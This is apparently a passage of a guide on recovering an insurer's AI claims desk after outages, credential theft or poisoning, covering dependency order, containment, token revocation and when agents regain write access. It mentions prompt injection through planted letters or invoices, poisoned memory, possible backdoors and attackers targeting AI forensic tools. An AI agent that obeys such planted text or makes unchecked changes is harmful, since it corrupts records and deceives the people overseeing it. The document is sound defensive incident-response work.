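|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Nothing | 2 | Hour 2 |
| New credentials | Identity service | 3 | Hour 5 |
| Model gateway | New credentials | 1 | Hour 6 |
| Logs | New credentials | 1 | Hour 6 |
| Claims system | New credentials | 3 | Hour 8 |
| Document store | New credentials | 4 | Hour 9 |
| Manual claims handling | Claims system, document store | 0 | Hour 9 |
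| Re-embedding | Document store | 14 | Hour 23 |
| Retrieval tests | Re-embedding, gateway | 2 | Hour 25 |
| Search assistant | Retrieval tests | 0 | Hour 25 |
| Agent, read-only | Retrieval tests, claims system, logs | 1 | Hour 26 |
| Agent with write access | Four supervised hours | 4 | Hour 30 |

Handlers can start work 16 hours before the assistant returns. With a nightly list of open claims, they could phone the most urgent claimants sooner, but they could not record a payment until the claims system was back at hour 8.

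### The longest path

The assistant returns at hour 25 because five steps must happen in sequence: identity (2 hours), credentials (3), document store (4), re-embedding (14) and tests (2). This is the critical path, the longest path through the map. Restoring the gateway in half the time would not bring the assistant back sooner, because the gateway is ready at hour 6 and the tests do not start until hour 23.

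How late a component can safely be restored depends on the goal. The claims system could be restored 17 hours late without delaying the agent, but only one hour late without delaying the handlers.

The timetable assumes enough engineers to restore several components at once. If one engineer has to restore both the claims system and the document store after hour 5, handlers wait until hour 12 regardless of the order. The engineer should still restore the document store first, because re-embedding can then run unattended from hour 9 instead of hour 12.

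Re-embedding accounts for most of the wait. If the insurer has a saved index that staff have verified, loading it takes one hour. Engineers still have to restore the document store first, because it holds the current permissions and the letters that have arrived since they saved the index.

| | Re-embed everything | Load the saved index |
|---|---|---|
| Manual claims handling | Hour 9 | Hour 9 |
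| Search assistant | Hour 25 | Hour 12 |
| Agent, read-only | Hour 26 | Hour 13 |
| Agent with write access | Hour 30 | Hour 17 |

An insurer without a verified index can save time in other ways. Seven machines could finish the embedding in two hours, which would bring the assistant back at hour 13. Engineers could also embed the insurer's guidelines before the archive of old claims. If the guidelines make up 20,000 of the 10 million passages, one machine can embed them in 100 seconds. After two hours of tests, the assistant could answer questions about the rules shortly after hour 11, while the machine is still embedding the archive.

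The time of day also matters, because people have to supervise the agent. Suppose everything fails at midnight and handlers work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. With full re-embedding, the read-only agent is ready at 2 a.m. on the second day but has no handlers to supervise it until 9 a.m. It gets write access at 1 p.m., at hour 37 instead of hour 30. With the saved index, the read-only agent is ready at 1 p.m. on the first day and gets write access at 5 p.m.

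The desk receives 50 claims an hour, and handlers alone can process 30. If the read-only agent saves them no time, the backlog when write access returns is 240 claims after full re-embedding, or 160 with the saved index. The full desk clears ten backlogged claims an hour on top of new ones, so the saved index shortens the catch-up from three working days to two.

### Finding and breaking loops

Suppose the insurer keeps its recovery instructions only in the assistant's own index. Engineers need those instructions to restore the identity service, but they can read them only through the assistant, which cannot run until the identity service is back. The identity service was the only component in the table with no dependencies. Now it has one, so the sort has no component to start with.

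An offline copy of the instructions, on paper or on a laptop that works without the network, breaks the loop. Engineers no longer need the assistant to read the instructions, so they can delete that arrow and start the identity service at hour 0 as before. Somebody has to replace the copy whenever the instructions change. A good test is whether an engineer who did not write the instructions can use the copy to restore the identity service without asking for help.

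Circular dependencies are easy to miss because they cause no trouble while everything is running. For example, secrets storage may rely on the identity service to verify who is requesting a password, while the identity service's own administrator password is kept in secrets storage. If both fail together, administrators can't retrieve the password they need to restore the identity service. An emergency account whose password is kept in a physical safe solves this problem, provided that someone periodically checks that the password still works.

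Communication can also form a loop. If responders coordinate by company email, and email depends on the identity service, an outage of that service leaves them unable to organise the work of restoring email. NIST recommends a separate means of communication, partly because skilled intruders often monitor the systems that staff normally use.

### When recovery should start

NIST advises investigators to find out, before recovery begins, roughly what the intruder wants and how the intruder keeps getting back in. Otherwise, a visible repair may warn the intruder, who can switch to another way in that nobody has found. NIST accepts that a deadline, such as one set in a ransomware threat, may force an organisation to act on incomplete information.

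Finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system until the cause is understood. For the claims desk, that plan has to cover more than a day of handling claims by hand. After two working weeks, 1,600 claims would be waiting.

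The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) suggests that responders contain an incident by resetting a model's memory, quarantining a RAG system's data sources or disabling an agent's tools, depending on the system's design. They should take forensic copies first, including the state of the vector database, because resetting the memory could delete the planted note that explains the damage.

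Staff need to quickly stop an agent that is changing records, even if this alerts the attacker, because each hour adds more changes for them to sort through. AWS's *Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends saving the evidence, then revoking such an agent's credentials to isolate it within minutes. Investigators have a better reason to watch for a few hours when an intruder is only reading files, though the insurer then has to accept that the intruder may take more data.

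### Checks between stages

NIST recommends dividing recovery into stages with exit criteria, meaning conditions that staff must meet before they leave a stage. The claims desk could use these:

| Stage | Condition for moving on | Danger if staff skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Every administrator account has an owner whom staff have spoken to. | The intruder issues himself new credentials. |
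| New credentials | The old tokens no longer work. | The intruder follows the recovery from inside. |
| Document store | Staff have compared the files with a trusted copy and set aside the suspect ones. | The pipeline embeds planted text again. |
| Vector database | A small batch of passages gives good search results. | Engineers embed 10 million passages with the wrong settings. |
| Search assistant | The retrieval and permission tests pass. | Handlers rely on wrong rules or see restricted files. |
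| Agent, read-only | Its drafts agree with handlers' decisions, and its emergency stop works. | Bad drafts become bad records. |

An identity service may still be unsafe even if staff can log in. An intruder who controls an account that manages the user directory can keep that access throughout the recovery. NIST also lists forgotten administrator accounts and service accounts as ways for an intruder to keep access through a recovery. The check therefore covers who owns each account.

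Checks add time, but mistakes found late take longer to fix. If engineers learn at hour 25 that they used the wrong passage length, they have to repeat 14 hours of embedding and two of tests, so the assistant returns at hour 41. Embedding 1,000 passages first takes five seconds and would probably reveal the mistake. Even a check that takes an hour saves time on average if it prevents those 16 hours of repeated work more than once in 16 recoveries.

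### Why old tokens go before agents return

If engineers restart the agent with a stolen token, the thief can still use that token, and the claims system records both the agent's and the thief's actions under the same name, so staff cannot tell them apart. Engineers should therefore stop the agent, revoke its old tokens, including refresh tokens, and confirm that the old tokens fail before issuing new ones. Otherwise, a thief whose old token can read secrets storage might collect the new tokens too.

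Disconnecting the agent's machine from the network does not stop a thief from using a stolen token elsewhere. In workshop abstracts published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containing agents requires limiting what they are authorised to do, and that isolating part of a network is not enough. Zenity sells security for agents, but the Salesloft Drift theft supports his point because the stolen tokens worked without Drift's software.

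Cloud providers give similar instructions. Google Cloud, for example, tells customers with a compromised agent to delete the running instance that carries the agent's identity, and to disable any compromised service account and its keys. Revoking a key may also stop a program that staff had overlooked, but the failure at least identifies the program.

### Why write access returns last

A handler can reject a bad draft from a read-only agent, but an agent with write access puts its mistakes into the claims system, where other people build on them. An agent with write access also depends on more components being right than anything else at the desk. A planted letter, an outdated permission or a poisoned memory can each lead it to make a wrong change, so the insurer needs to check all of them before the agent can write.

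During the four supervised hours, the agent drafts changes and handlers enter the ones they agree with. At 30 claims an hour, they review 120. An agent that got one claim in 40 wrong would have a 5 per cent chance of completing all 120 without an error (0.975¹²⁰). An error-free run is therefore good evidence that the agent doesn't make frequent mistakes, but not that it is free of a backdoor.

An organisation can also restore write access in parts. The agent might update claim statuses on the first day and propose payments on the second. Leach recommends that organisations decide before an incident what evidence they will require to restore an agent's autonomy. If managers set the standard during the incident, with hundreds of claims waiting, they may be tempted to lower it.

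### Orders for three kinds of incident

The timed example began with stolen credentials, but the order changes if the cause is an ordinary outage or poisoned documents. The times below assume that the insurer has a clean saved index and, for the outage, that the failure was in its own data centre.

| | Outage | Credential theft | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Find the failed component. | Stop the agents and revoke the stolen tokens. | Stop the assistant and agent, copy the evidence and quarantine the suspect files. |
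| Credentials | Keep them. | Replace all that the thief could reach. | Keep them, unless the attacker used one to get in. |
| Data to restore | The latest copy | The latest copy that the thief could not have changed | A copy from before the poisoning |
| Manual claims handling | Hour 6 | Hour 9 | At once, using a checked copy of the guidelines |
| Search assistant | Hour 9 | Hour 12 | 3 hours after staff find the planted text |
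| Agent, read-only | Hour 10 | Hour 13 | 4 hours after |
| Agent with write access | Hour 14 | Hour 17 | 8 hours after |

Recovery from an outage is three hours shorter throughout because nobody has to replace credentials. The insurer may also shorten the four supervised hours if it can show that nobody has changed the agent or its data. If only the hosted model's provider has failed, the insurer has nothing to rebuild and can switch to its fallback model or wait.

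After a credential theft, most of the software may be intact, but the insurer cannot trust the accounts that control it. Engineers may have to rebuild machines as well as replace credentials, as Hugging Face did.

Poisoning has the shortest technical recovery time, but its total recovery time is the hardest to predict. Loading and testing the index takes three hours, while finding the planted text may take minutes or weeks. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing poisoned data before reconstructing the embeddings.

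Many incidents combine these causes. If an intruder used a stolen credential to plant documents, the insurer should follow the credential-theft order up to the document store and then the poisoning order, because an intruder who still had access could replant the documents as fast as staff removed them. When the cause is unclear, the insurer can start by treating the incident as credential theft, which wastes three hours if the cause turns out to be a power failure.

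### Should AI come back last?

The dependency map puts most of the claims desk's AI near the end because the assistant and agent need many other components. Those who favor restoring AI last would have engineers leave it there even when they could restore it sooner. Their reason is that an AI component can run normally while giving wrong answers, which makes it harder to check than a file server. If people can do the work in the meantime, the insurer loses time and pays overtime during the delay, whereas with a bad agent it may lose money and private data that it cannot get back.

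The argument depends on people being able to do the work. A firm that has automated half its claims for years may have neither the staff nor the practice to take over. Some work was never manual. A bank that checks thousands of card payments a second cannot use people for this, so it needs a simpler automatic substitute, such as fixed limits on payment amounts.

A particular desk can calculate whether it has time for full re-embedding. Suppose the insurer can tolerate 400 waiting claims, everything fails at midnight, and full re-embedding delays the agent's write access until 1 p.m. on the second day. If handlers manage 30 claims an hour, 240 are waiting by then, so the insurer can wait. If they are out of practice and manage only 10 an hour, the queue reaches 400 at 11 a.m. that day, before the agent returns. With the saved index, the agent is back at the end of the first day, when the slower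 handlers have 320 claims waiting.

Little evidence exists on how quickly claims handlers lose such skills, so the insurer has to test its own handlers. One day a year without the agent would give it a measured figure to replace the 30. If the result is poor, the insurer can restore the read-only assistant early, with only the guidelines in its database. Handlers would then have help from about hour 11, and no AI component could change a claim.

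Responders may need AI before anyone else does. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AI-assisted reconstruction of the timeline among the measures that worked at Hugging Face, whose team ran a model on its own machines. Such a model is separate from the claims agent. It can run on an isolated machine, with its own files and a copy of the logs, before the identity service is back. Responders can therefore restore this model first and still leave the agent's write access until last.

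The investigators' model has its own risks because the logs it reads contain text that the attacker wrote. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. The model should also have no credentials that can change the systems under investigation. If it recommends deleting an account, a person can check the logs before deleting it.

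When an AI component should return therefore depends on how much of its work people can do by hand, whether it can change anything, and whether the insurer has a clean copy to restore. An agent that can make payments and has no trustworthy backup should stay offline even if the queue is long. A search tool with a tested index can return as soon as the components it needs are ready.

### Official advice and exercises

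NIST's contingency and recovery guides predate today's AI agents. Their advice on dependencies still applies, but they contain no tests for embeddings or an agent's memory. NIST's current guide to cybersecurity incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the guide does not presume that defenders use AI. An organisation whose responders depend on a model therefore has to add that dependency to its own plan.

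NIST has not decided how much its guidance needs to change. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from the misuse or malfunction of those systems. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed an update to the incident response guide as future work.

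The most recent official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026. For the recovery stage, it recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume activity. This supports restoring agents late, though the agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They say only that it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

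The document also focuses on agents that take significant actions without instruction. The agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction, so a claims agent that followed a hidden instruction in an invoice would fall outside their main definition. An insurer can still use the containment advice, but it needs a separate plan to clean up its documents and the agent's memory.

Few organisations seem to have got that far. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that not many have updated their response plans for AI incidents. He is giving his opinion as a lawyer who advises companies on such matters, and he cites no survey figures.

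Exercises on AI incidents have not shown which order of restoration works best. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry attended CISA's first, at a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. It aimed to find opportunities to share information, assess participants' response procedures and identify improvements. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* describes a second exercise, which added organisations that run critical infrastructure. CISA used it to refine a playbook that "facilitates voluntary information sharing", according to the agency's press release. Both were tabletop exercises, in which people discuss what they would do. These discussions can reveal gaps such as a missing phone number, but they don't measure how long a database takes to load.

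No published trial appears to have restored the same AI system in two orders and compared the results. The arguments for returning write access last and for bringing some AI back early therefore rest on incidents and on reasoning about dependencies. NIST's draft guide for manufacturing, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), offers a possible starting point for filling this gap. NIST worked with companies to develop attack scenarios and a recovery method based on them.

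An insurer can run a smaller version on a copy of the claims desk. Leach proposes an exercise that combines a silent model failure, a problem at a supplier and a decision to suspend an agent's autonomy. To test the restoration order as well, engineers could shut down the whole copy, rebuild it from the offline instructions and time each stage. They could also plant a false rule in the guidelines beforehand, without telling the people who run the checks, and record whether anyone finds it before the agent regains write access.
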